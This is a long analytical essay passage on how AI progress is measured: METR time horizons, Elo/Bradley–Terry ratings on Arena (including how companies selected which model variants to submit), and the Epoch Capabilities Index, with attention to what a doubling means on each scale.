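
The fitted f is the flexible curve from the previous section, nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. To double its horizon from h to 2h, an AI needs enough extra ability to match the rise in f between those lengths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that f rises by 0.1 per doubling in the flat stretch and by 1 per doubling above it. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so going from 3 minutes to 30 means handling tasks 0.33 units harder, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours means handling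 tasks 3.3 units harder. Both steps have the same height on METR's chart. So even on a log scale, equal increases in the horizon do not represent equal increases in ability across METR's whole range.

How people spend their time on short tasks may help explain the flat stretch. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes an appendix in which METR reviewed recordings of 50 baseliners' attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this overhead varies from task to task for reasons that do not affect an AI, the recorded time is a poor guide to difficulty. A constant overhead would instead make difficulty climb steeply over a narrow range of recorded times. For example, five extra minutes on every task would turn a one-minute job and a four-minute job into tasks of six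 and nine minutes.

A flexible curve can also fit chance patterns in the data, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on families of tasks that were not used to fit it. They kept each of the 79 families whole so that close variants of a task could not appear in both the fitting data and the test data.

The comparisons used four scoring rules. Two score all the predicted probabilities, one by squared error and the other with heavy penalties for confident mistakes. The other two score only the horizons, by checking whether successes and failures fall on the right side of the estimated 50% and 80% lengths. Combining the four rules with three ways of weighting the task families gave twelve comparisons, and in all of them the flexible curve did better than a variant of METR's method. That variant had done better than the published version in eleven of the twelve.

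For most individual AIs, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. For the strongest AIs, the curves from all the methods are nearly the same, because their horizons lie well above the flat stretch. The unequal steps therefore mainly affect the period when GPT-4 and similar models were the strongest. Between half an hour and about 30 hours, doubling the horizon seems to take a roughly constant amount of ability.

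### What a doubling of METR's number means on these tasks

Nguyen and Fithian also tried leaving human time out of the final result. They converted each AI's estimated ability α into minutes with the formula 2^(u + v·α), choosing the constants u and v to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The rescaled abilities account for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). They match METR's horizons visibly better than the horizons from the flexible curve do.

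This is probably because an AI's estimated ability depends on its results on all the tasks, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has little effect on it. METR's straight-line method also uses the whole range, so its result is close to a measure of ability. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if the true curve bends, one should not call the result a time horizon, although it may still be a useful measure.

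Doubling METR's time horizon corresponds to a fairly exact change in the odds of success, whether or not capability is proportional to time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the typical slope on METR's own tasks at about 0.6, meaning that the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. If all agents have this slope, an agent with twice the horizon of another has e^0.6, or about 1.8, times the odds of success on every task. A 50% chance of success becomes 65%, and a 90% chance becomes 94%.

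Doubling the odds of success on every task takes 1.15 doublings of the horizon. At a horizon doubling time of 3.6 months, the odds would double every 4.2 months, and ability on the logarithmic scale would rise by the same amount each month. These two descriptions are equivalent, so METR's data cannot show whether progress is really exponential or linear. The data support a claim about odds of success on a set of mostly software tasks, which is narrower than a claim about capability.

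The claim about odds requires all agents to share a slope, but METR's published method fits a separate slope for each agent. As a result, an agent's horizon can fall when its results improve or rise when they worsen. When Lewis edited METR's data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on all the short tasks it had failed, its horizon fell by about 25%. The stronger invented agent of the previous section has a fitted horizon of 29 hours. Changing one of its ten successes on the 15-minute task to a failure raises that horizon to about 138 hours, because the fitted line becomes shallower and crosses 50% at a much longer task length.

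An agent with strictly worse results can therefore have a longer horizon, so horizons may not even rank agents correctly, as an ordinal scale must. If agents attempt the same tasks equally often, fitting them all with the same slope prevents this, because the agent with more successes then always has the longer horizon.

### Where task length predicts success

A time horizon is useful only if longer tasks are harder for AI. METR's cross-domain study checked this on existing benchmarks by estimating how much the odds of success fall each time task length doubles. METR considered a horizon meaningless for a benchmark if the odds fell by less than a factor of 1.28 for more than half of the models.

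Task length predicted models' success on METR's own tasks, and did so more strongly on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The slope of this relation was also consistent on mathematics competitions. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, length predicted success for a weak model such as GPT-4 Turbo but hardly at all for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions correctly.

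Both the level and the growth rate of the time horizon varied across the kinds of task for which METR could estimate one, so a doubling time needs to be given for a specific kind of task. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for mock mathematics competitions doubled about every three months, and that of Tesla's self-driving system about every 20 months. In a later note, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

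Some of METR's estimates also assume the relation they would need to test. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which is not enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope, so METR assumed its own typical slope of 0.6 for them. This can make growth look too fast. LiveCodeBench, for example, has a much steeper slope, and when METR applied the assumed slope to its overall scores, the horizon appeared to grow faster than it did in the full data.

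The test failed for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this slow decline puts the model's 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes of video. Long videos contain irrelevant footage, so METR also compared GPT-4o mini's success rate with the length of only the segments needed for the answer. Each doubling of that length lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero. METR suspects that a longer video does not require more steps of reasoning, because the question stays about the same length.

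A task is long in METR's sense only if it requires a chain of dependent steps. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* notes that AI systems quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. METR does not count such a search as a long task, because many people could divide the text among themselves. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. Requiring dependent steps makes time horizons more coherent but excludes much of the work that people are paid for by the hour.

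Results on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs with the prices clients paid, are a problem for the argument from wages. Price should be a decent proxy for hours of work, yet OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on expensive jobs than on cheap ones. METR found this surprising, since the jobs resemble its own software tasks, and still had no explanation in its later note. A "price horizon" in dollars would be meaningless on this benchmark, even though dollars are a familiar unit with a true zero.

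The broadest evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). It covers 6,648 tasks that involve text and on which AI might save time, drawn from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Experienced workers estimated how long each example would take a person and rated answers from 41 language models. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

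Mertens and colleagues found that the log-odds of success fell by only 0.27 for a tenfold increase in task length, compared with 1.08 in METR's data. In half of the 22 job families, including legal work and healthcare support, they found no statistically significant relation between success and task length. Even in the family with the steepest decline, the odds fell by a factor of only about 1.12 per doubling of task length, well below METR's cut-off of 1.28.

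Errors in the workers' estimates of task length would flatten the curve, but to explain the whole gap, the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 in either direction. Neither removing the shortest tasks from METR's data nor fitting each model separately closed the gap. Mertens and colleagues think it is more likely that the gap exists because METR's tasks are more deterministic. The design of their survey may also have contributed. Each task had to fit into one prompt, and models had to answer in at most 700 words, which probably excludes most work made up of many dependent steps.

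A flat curve produces a dramatic doubling time. Mertens and colleagues report that the task length leading models could handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates. Over the same period, success on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70% in five quarters, and failures were on course to halve in 2.2 to 2.8 years. Both results come from the same fitted equation. The doubling time is the log-odds lost when a task's length doubles, divided by the log-odds gained per year:

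doubling time = 0.27 · log₁₀ 2 / 0.36 ≈ 0.23 years, or 2.7 months.

With METR's steeper slope of 1.08, the same yearly gain of 0.36 would produce a doubling time of nearly 11 months. As the curve gets flatter, the doubling time shrinks toward zero even if the models improve no faster, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by changes in success rates. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When an answer had to be better than an average worker's, task length doubled faster (every 1.6 months), but failures took longer to halve (3.2 to 4.5 years).

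### Doublings that get easier

Nobody has reliably measured the curve f beyond about 30 hours of human time, so the next doublings may require larger or smaller gains in ability than the last ones. Some forecasters expect them to require smaller gains. They reason that a two-year project needs much the same skills as a one-year project, such as planning and noticing mistakes, whereas a one-hour task may need skills that a one-minute task does not.

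This means that the conversion curve f flattens out at long lengths. An AI whose ability rises steadily could then follow the hypothetical future in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so its horizon would become infinite after a finite time.

Current data provide little evidence about whether this will happen. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) compares forecasts from four trajectories that fit METR's results equally well. Its model, like Nguyen and Fithian's, lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The horizon would reach 125 years of human time between mid-2031 and late 2033 with steady exponential growth, or between mid-2028 and early 2032 with accelerating growth.

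*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different measure, on which growth is already much faster. METR asks at what length an agent succeeds half the time, but people also fail more often on longer tasks. The proposal compares the agent with METR's own baseliners, and its human-relative horizon is the length up to which the agent is more reliable than they are. If the log-odds of success are α + β·log₂ t for the agent and α_h + β_h·log₂ t for the baseliners, with t in minutes, the two lines cross at

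H = 2^((α_h − α) / (β − β_h)).

GPT-5's human-relative horizon is about 4.5 hours, compared with 2.3 hours on METR's measure. The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

The formula divides by the difference between two slopes, so it becomes unstable as the slopes approach each other. The baseliners' slope is about −0.39, GPT-5's is −0.58, and Opus 4.5's is −0.40. The lines for Opus 4.5 and the baseliners are almost parallel and cross at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The proposal does not present this number as a literal estimate.

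The task length at which an agent and people have the same success rate is also extremely sensitive to the human results, because the two fitted lines are nearly parallel. On the fitted curve, human baseliners succeed on only 22% of 16-hour tasks, and METR says that many of them failed for reasons unrelated to task length. If the true rate were 50%, the horizon of Opus 4.5 on this measure would be 36 minutes. Comparing agents with people is sensible, but it is better to report both success rates at each task length than the point where the lines meet.

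### An infinite horizon

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares METR's horizon to the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it fails. If an agent has a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable error for every minute of human work in a task, its chance of completing a task of n minutes is 0.99^n, which falls to 50% at 69 minutes. In this simple model, doubling the horizon to 138 minutes requires halving the error rate to 0.5%.

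The model is only approximate. It implies that the 80% horizon is 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but in METR's 2025 data it was four to six times shorter. Still, the model shows how the horizon can grow without limit as the error rate falls to zero, even though the share of minutes free of fatal errors rises only from 99% to 100%.

Ord suggests that an infinite time horizon may be an artefact, like the infinity that early descriptions of black holes placed at the black hole's edge. Physicists later showed that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates and not from anything physical. On Ord's account, an infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI does the kinds of tasks in the benchmark with perfect reliability at any length. Such an AI might still be unable to learn continually or from few examples, and another AI might solve much harder problems of the same kind with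 less computing power.

An infinite time horizon may not require perfect reliability. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, models succeeded on 68% of healthcare support tasks, with no clear decline on longer ones. If the success rate doesn't fall with task length, it never reaches 50%, so the 50% horizon for this work is already infinite, even though about a third of the answers need editing or replacement.

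### From a longer horizon to automation

The horizon does not measure how much human labour remains, which employers need to know when they plan to hand over work. Some tasks are worth automating only if an agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are harmful or hard to notice. With METR's typical slope of 0.6, an agent's 98% horizon is about 1/90 of its 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be reliable enough only for tasks of up to about 27 minutes. This estimate is right only if the logistic curve holds at such high success rates, which METR has too few tasks to check.

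METR says that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent with twice the horizon might need half as many human interventions, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to fix. If a project used to need four half-hour interventions and now needs two one-hour interventions, the person supervising it still spends two hours. METR says that converting horizons into a speed-up would require recording how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing parts of the work by hand, for tasks of different lengths and agents with different horizons.

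## Elo-style ratings and the odds of winning

METR rates an agent by the length of the tasks it completes. An Elo rating instead rates a competitor by its results against other competitors, so nobody has to time tasks or judge their difficulty. Chess federations use Elo ratings for people, and researchers use them for chess and Go programs and for chatbots whose answers people compare in pairs. The rating has no true zero, but it is the logarithm of a quantity that has one, so that quantity can meaningfully double.

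### From strengths to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s, gives each competitor a positive number called its strength, s. The odds of A beating B are the ratio of their strengths:

odds = s_A / s_B.

In a comment on *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Ord compares this to a raffle. Each player puts tickets into a hat in proportion to their strength, and a single draw decides the winner. A player with 30 tickets beats a player with 10 three times in four, so the stronger player's odds of winning are 3 to 1.

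An Elo rating is a logarithm of strength, stretched and shifted to give convenient numbers:

R = 400 · log₁₀ s + c.

Subtracting one rating from another removes the constant c, so the odds depend only on the gap:

odds = 10^((R_A − R_B) / 400).

| Rating gap | Odds for the stronger side | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 64% |
| 120.4 | 2 | 67% |
| 240.8 | 4 | 80% |
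| 400 | 10 | 91% |

Shifting every rating by 1,000 points would not change any predictions, so a percentage increase in a rating has no fixed meaning. A rise from 1,400 to 1,540 is 10%, but if every rating were 1,000 points lower, the same rise would be from 400 to 540, or 35%. In both cases, the odds of beating an unchanged opponent grow by a factor of 2.24.

Strengths are on a ratio scale because multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the odds of winning. A competitor with zero strength always loses. Zero strength corresponds to a rating of minus infinity, so it never appears on a leaderboard.

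The odds double when the rating rises by 400 · log₁₀ 2, or 120.4 points. If a rating rises by r points a year against a fixed opponent, the odds double every

T = 12 · 120.4 / r months.

At a steady 100 points a year, the odds therefore double every 14.4 months. The 400 in the formula is a convention too. Replacing it with 200 would halve both the yearly rise and the number of points per doubling, so the doubling time T would stay the same. Ord would have preferred to use strengths directly instead of converting them to ratings, since the base of the logarithm, the multiplier and the starting point were all chosen to match an older chess scale.

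### One trend, two descriptions

Chess programs have gained rating points at a roughly constant rate. According to Ord, some papers conclude from this that AI is improving only linearly at chess, and faster in other domains, but overlook that the rating is logarithmic in the odds of winning. The same results show the odds of beating a player of fixed strength growing exponentially, so the contrast with other domains may come entirely from the choice of scale. Progress on METR's time horizon can also be described as either linear or exponential, depending on the scale.

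*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* extends the resemblance between the two measures by treating a task as an opponent. Suppose a task draws n_T random numbers, an AI model draws n_M, and the model succeeds if it draws the highest number. Each of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the odds of success are n_M / n_T, as in a Bradley–Terry contest. If n_T is proportional to the time a person needs, then the model's strength is proportional to its time horizon, and doubling the horizon doubles its odds on every task.

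This predicts that the log-odds of success fall by one unit for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of human time. In METR's 2025 data, the fitted slopes for AI models range from 0.71 to 1.13. Most are somewhat below 1, which would be expected if errors in the human times flatten the curve. So a time horizon is roughly a kind of strength, and its logarithm is roughly a kind of Elo rating.

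In some games, strength also rises with a physical input, such as computing power. The same post cites a study of the board game Hex in which a program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the time. This corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, or 120 Elo points per doubling of compute. If computing power doubled every 18 months, this rule would add about 800 points a decade. The post describes that as a slight overestimate for chess, though close to the fastest progress observed.

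Some claims about growth hold for both ratings and strengths. If a rating starts to rise twice as fast, the doubling time of the odds halves, so both scales show the same speed-up. Ord points out that growth to infinity by a finite date would also appear on both, because the logarithm of a quantity grows without limit whenever the quantity does. Whether growth is faster than exponential, however, can depend on the scale. If a rating grew with the square of time, strength would outgrow every exponential, but the rating would eventually fall behind any growing exponential.

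### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known Elo-style ranking of chatbots is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models chosen at random answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment now depend partly on the scores from these votes.

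At first the operators, a research group called LMSYS, adjusted the ratings after every vote, as chess federations do after every game. They switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all votes at once in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update published when the site had about 130,000 votes. Updating after each game suits people because their skill changes, but a released model normally stays the same, so early votes are as informative about it as late ones.

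The fitted strengths are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose voters prefer A to B at odds of 1.5 and B to C at odds of 2. Strengths of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C reproduce both results. They also predict that voters will prefer A to C at odds of 3, even if nobody has compared those two.

Votes determine only the gaps between ratings, so the software must also set a starting point, for instance by fixing one model's rating or the average rating. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announced the public release of the ranking code, gives an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1,124. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* ranked that model tenth in January 2026, which implies a rating of roughly 1,450 on the public leaderboard. Most of this difference of more than 300 points must come from the two lists using different starting points.

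A starting point can also move over time. If the software held the average rating constant, adding weak models would raise the rating of every model already listed. If it held one model's rating constant, a change in how much voters like that model would shift all the other ratings.

### The top score in 2026

Two versions of the text conversation leaderboard, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2026) from January and Arena (2026) from November, show how the best models progressed over 310 days.

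| | 16 January 2026 | 22 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top rating | 1,490 | 1,527 |
| Average of the top five | 1,475 | 1,516 |
| Votes | 5.0 million | 9.2 million |
| Models | 298 | 427 |

The top rating rose by 37 points from January to November, which corresponds to odds of 1.24. Voters comparing the two leaders would prefer the newer one's answer about 55% of the time. At this pace, the odds double every 33 months. The January rating has a margin of error of 5 points. If the November rating has the same margin and the errors are independent, the doubling time could be from 28 to 41 months. Using the average of the top five ratings instead gives a doubling time of 30 months.

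These figures depend on the dates of the two snapshots. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that the January leader, Gemini 3 Pro, joined on 18 November 2025, and that the November leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, joined after late October 2026. Measured between the dates the two models joined, the 37-point rise took nearly a year, which implies a doubling time of a little over three years.

Comparing ratings from a single fit is safer. By November, Gemini 3 Pro had fallen to 24th place, below a model rated 1,493, so it was at least 34 points behind the new leader. Because both models were rated on the same scale on the same date, an upward drift of the whole scale cannot explain the gain.

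Progress looks much faster over a longer period. Arena's account of its history gives the average rating of the top five as a little over 1,000 in May 2023. Between then and January 2026, the odds of winning doubled almost four times, or about once every eight months. The pace on Arena then seems to have fallen to about a quarter of its earlier rate, in a year when the share of projects completed on the Remote Labor Index doubled about every three months. Either the contest changed or voters' preferences stopped reflecting much of the improvement, and there is evidence for both.

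### What a vote leaves out

A vote records which answer someone preferred, but not by how much. One small improvement that every voter noticed and liked would give a new model enormous odds of beating the old one. Its odds might hardly change if it instead stopped making serious factual errors that voters couldn't check.

Easy prompts also limit the odds of winning. Suppose that on half of all prompts two models give equally good answers and voters choose at random. Even if the newer model wins every vote on the other half, it wins only 75% overall, which is odds of 3 to 1, or 191 rating points. Further improvement on that other half can't raise the odds. As models get better at ordinary requests, the share of prompts on which their answers are equally good probably grows, so the doubling time of the odds would lengthen even if progress on the other prompts continued as before.

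Arena describes its text leaderboard as a test of everyday chat. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502 points, one point below Claude Opus 4.6, which had joined the leaderboard nine months earlier. With ratings this close, voters should be about equally likely to prefer either model. But on the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 completed far more projects than any model could a year earlier. Its gains in long, complicated work mostly don't show when people compare single answers to everyday questions.

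The rule for deciding a winner also affects the doubling time. If a majority of three independent voters decided each contest, instead of a single voter, odds of 2 would become 2.9 and odds of 10 would become 42. An improvement from the first level to the second would count as 2.3 doublings with one voter and 3.9 with three, so the doubling time would be 40% shorter even though the models, their answers and the voters' tastes were the same. Strength has a true zero under either rule, but the two rules define different quantities.

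### When strengths do not multiply

Ratios of strengths are useful only if they hold across opponents. In the earlier example, the votes between A and B and between B and C implied that voters would prefer A to C 75% of the time. If they actually prefer A only 60% of the time, no three strengths match all the results, and the fitted strengths are a compromise that is wrong for every pair. A model's odds could then double against one opponent while rising by only half against another, so the model would have no single doubling time.

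In the extreme case, preferences run in a circle. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of prompt, and voters always rank the models A > B > C on the first kind, B > C > A on the second, and C > A > B on the third. Overall, they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same rating and predict even odds for every pair.

Arena's rankings vary by prompt category in ways that could produce such circles. In the January overview, GPT-5.2 on its high setting was 16th overall, but it ranked first in one category and 33rd in another. Claude Opus 4.5 was fifth overall and first in three categories, while the overall leader was fourth in two. These reversals show that a model's strength depends on the prompt, and that its overall rating depends on how often visitors ask each kind of question. They do not prove that overall preferences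 form a circle, since differences between categories can average out.

Comparisons across several years rely most heavily on multiplying odds. The 2026 leaders are about 500 points above those of May 2023, which implies odds of about 18 to 1, or a 95% chance that a voter would prefer the newer model's answer. Arena can't collect new votes for models it has retired, so this estimate depends on a chain of comparisons through the models released in between. A small but consistent error in each link would compound along the chain.

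### When the contest changes between dates

Arena's operators have repeatedly changed which votes they count and how. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) introduced an adjustment for style, because voters tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. The adjusted model is

ln(odds) = ln s_A − ln s_B + β₁·x₁ + … + β₄·x₄,

where the x's describe how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold passages and list items, and the β's estimate how much voters care about each. Arena reports that GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most leading models after the adjustment, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. An adjusted rating gives the odds that voters would prefer a model's answer if both answers had the same length and formatting. That is a reasonable thing to estimate, but its doubling time need not match that of the raw votes.

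The changelog lists several changes to the data since then. In July 2025, LMArena removed about 10% of votes because they came from heavily repeated prompts, and began giving more weight to pairings that occur less often. In September it removed users with statistically odd voting patterns. In January 2026, days before the first snapshot in the table, it rebuilt the data pipeline, which it says changed the rankings only slightly. Arena (2025) compared the prompts and votes in conversations from before and after a new interface launched in May 2025.

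The largest change between the two snapshots came in May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from the tenth of its ordinary one-model chats that it had been turning into contests between two models. These contests include earlier conversation, and their requests are longer, harder and more often about programming. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had produced the earlier part of the conversation, so it added terms to its rating model to correct both biases. These corrections make ratings on a given date fairer, but they do not restore the earlier mix of prompts. About 45% of the votes behind the November leaderboard were not in the January total.

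The top score rose only 37 points, so small shifts in ratings have a large effect on the doubling time. If changes to the contest had added 10 points to the newest models' ratings, the true doubling time would be 45 months instead of 33, and if they had taken 10 points away, it would be 26 months. The ratings of individual models also drift. A newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko lists Claude Fable 5 at 1,510 in June 2026, six points higher than its November rating, though sampling error could explain the difference.

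### Choosing which model to submit

A company can also raise its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at Cohere Labs, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions, examined two million Arena contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies could test models privately and choose which scores to disclose. Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. The study also found that large companies received much more of the voting data, which helped them tune models to Arena's prompts, and that Arena's operators had retired many models without notice. Cohere has an interest in the outcome because its own models are on the leaderboard, but the paper documents these practices in detail.

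Luck alone gives a company that selects this way a modest advantage. On the January leaderboard, a model with about 4,800 votes had a margin of error of 9 points. If 27 equally good variants each had that margin, the highest-scoring one would, on average, score about 9 points above its true rating. That is more than the 7 points between first and second place in November. The advantage is larger if Arena's voters really do prefer some variants to others.

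Llama 4 shows how large the second effect can be. Meta submitted an experimental version customised to appeal to human voters. In the data LMArena released in July 2025, this version scored 1,067, between Grok 3 at 1,071 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,061. By January 2026 those two models were 50th and 53rd, and the public version of Llama 4 Maverick was 132nd. The style adjustment may explain part of the difference.

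In an April 2025 statement reprinted in Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection, added the public version to the leaderboard and promised to revise its policies. In an interview quoted in Willison (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the public version ranked lower because Meta had not tuned it for Arena, and that such leaderboards often reflect uses unlike those of ordinary customers.

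In September 2025, LMArena began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as preliminary until enough new votes arrived after their public release. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the leaderboard now includes only generally available models, and anyone can check the ranking with the published code and a released portion of the data. New votes remove the luck from a selected score because they are independent of the votes the company used to choose the model, but they cannot remove an advantage that comes from suiting the voters' tastes.

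This advantage affects a doubling time only if it changes between the two dates. If selection had added 10 points to the leading model's rating in both January and November, the two errors would cancel. If the new rules reduced the advantage from 10 points to zero over that period, the leaders' real progress would have been 47 points instead of the measured 37.

### A fixed opponent and a fixed contest

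Elo ratings can give a doubling time for the odds of beating a fixed opponent in a fixed kind of contest. To measure this for chatbots, a tester could keep an old model running and have similar groups of people compare its answers with each new model's, using the same prompts and voting rule each time. This doubling time would not depend on any starting point, and the tester would not need to assume that strengths multiply across opponents.

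The odds become hard to measure once the new models nearly always win. In 1,000 votes, a model with odds of 99 to 1 would lose about ten times and a model with odds of 199 to 1 about five times. Chance can easily produce a difference that small. The tester would then have to use a stronger opponent and link the two series of results by comparing the opponents with each other. From that point on, the doubling time would again depend on the assumption that strengths multiply.

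## The Epoch Capabilities Index and other composite indices

Leading models usually approach full marks on a benchmark within one to three years, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. Composite indices address this by combining benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts 41 of them on one scale, on which Epoch AI can compare models that have no test in common. Arena similarly compares chatbots that no voter has seen side by side, by linking them through votes on other models. Nobody can say what an ECI of zero would be, so it isn't meaningful to say that a score has doubled. It is harder to determine whether the scale has equal intervals.

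### Joining benchmarks through shared models

The index uses the statistical model of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is its discrimination and σ is the logistic curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. This is the extended form of item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. Discrimination therefore depends largely on how the benchmark's makers mixed their questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, a model that can answer one can soon answer most of them, and the curve is steep. A mix of easy and hard questions makes it shallow.

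Running the formula backwards turns two scores into a gap in capability:

C₁ − C₂ = (logit(s₁) − logit(s₂)) / α_b.

If one model scores 73% on a benchmark and another scores 27%, their log-odds are about 1 and −1, a difference of 2. The capability gap between them is two units if the benchmark's discrimination is 1, but one unit if it is 2.

Scores on one benchmark are not enough to determine its discrimination, because a large capability gap on a shallow curve can produce the same score difference as a small gap on a steep one. Scores from models that have taken two benchmarks provide the missing information. Here is an invented example with four models.

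| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 27% | – | 0 |
| X | 73% | 12% | 2 |
| Y | 82% | 27% | 2.5 |
| Z | – | 73% | 3.5 |

From X to Y, the log-odds rise by about 0.5 on the easy benchmark and 1 on the hard one, so the hard benchmark's discrimination is twice as high. If we set the easy benchmark's discrimination to 1 and W's capability to 0, X is at 2 and Y is at 2.5. From Y to Z, the log-odds on the hard benchmark rise by 2. At a discrimination of 2, that is one unit of capability, so Z is at 3.5.

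W and Z are 3.5 units apart although they share no benchmark, and that gap depends heavily on X and Y. If Y had scored 84% on the easy benchmark instead of 82%, Z would be at about 4.0.

The paper fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks jointly, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations that minimized the squared prediction errors, with a penalty on extreme values. Every model had results on at least four benchmarks, but fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score. Epoch AI has since changed the fitting method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. These estimates help in judging whether two models really differ, but the new method does not give the index a natural zero.

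### The anchors at 130 and 150

As in other item response models with varying discriminations, the zero point and unit of the capability scale are arbitrary. The Rosetta Stone paper set them by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common-sense reasoning about sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

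For the published index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the paper's scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes one unit on the paper's scale about 24 points. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. The size of that rise over GPT-5 depends on the scale, since it is 24 points on the published index but about one unit on the paper's scale.

| Scale | GPT-5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Rise |
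|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 150 | 174 | 16% |
| The paper's scale | 2.65 | about 3.66 | 38% |
| ECI with 140 subtracted | 10 | 34 | 240% |

Subtracting 140 from each index score turns a 16% rise into more than a tripling without changing any benchmark score. The ratio of two gaps between models is more stable. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, which is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the later gap is 1.2 times the earlier one in all three rows.

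Epoch AI's guidance on reading the index is consistent with an interval scale, such as Celsius. It calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves" and describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also considers the absolute slope of a trend meaningless, but treats a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress. Other quantities need not be linear in the index. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

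Unlike the freezing and boiling points of water, the two anchors can move relative to everything else. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so new results can shift the values of models whose own scores have not changed. Suppose new benchmarks widened the estimated gap between the anchor models from 0.84 to 0.95 of the paper's units, with Fable 5.2 still 1.01 units above GPT-5. Because the anchors stay at 130 and 150 by definition, Fable 5.2 would fall from 174 to 171. A comparison between two models should therefore use values from the same edition of the index.

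### What makes ten points equal to ten points

The index gets its intervals from the logistic curve, and a different link function would give different intervals. Statisticians also use asymmetric S-curves, for example, and the four invented models' capabilities can be recalculated with each of these. The table gives the later gaps as multiples of the first gap, which is between W and X.

| Curve | Formula | X to Y | Y to Z |
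|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Approaches 100% abruptly | p = 1 − e^(−e^z) | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Leaves 0% abruptly | p = e^(−e^(−z)) | 0.32 | 0.96 |

All three curves reproduce the six scores exactly and put the models in the same order. But Z's advance over Y is about half as large as X's advance over W with the first curve, less than a third as large with the second, and nearly as large with the third. If the models had come out a year apart, an analyst could use the same results to report three different trends in the pace of progress.

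The example has six scores and six values to estimate, so any curve will fit. But the Rosetta Stone paper had 1,324 scores and about 250 values to estimate. With far more scores than values, a badly wrong curve would leave visible errors, and an analyst could reject it.

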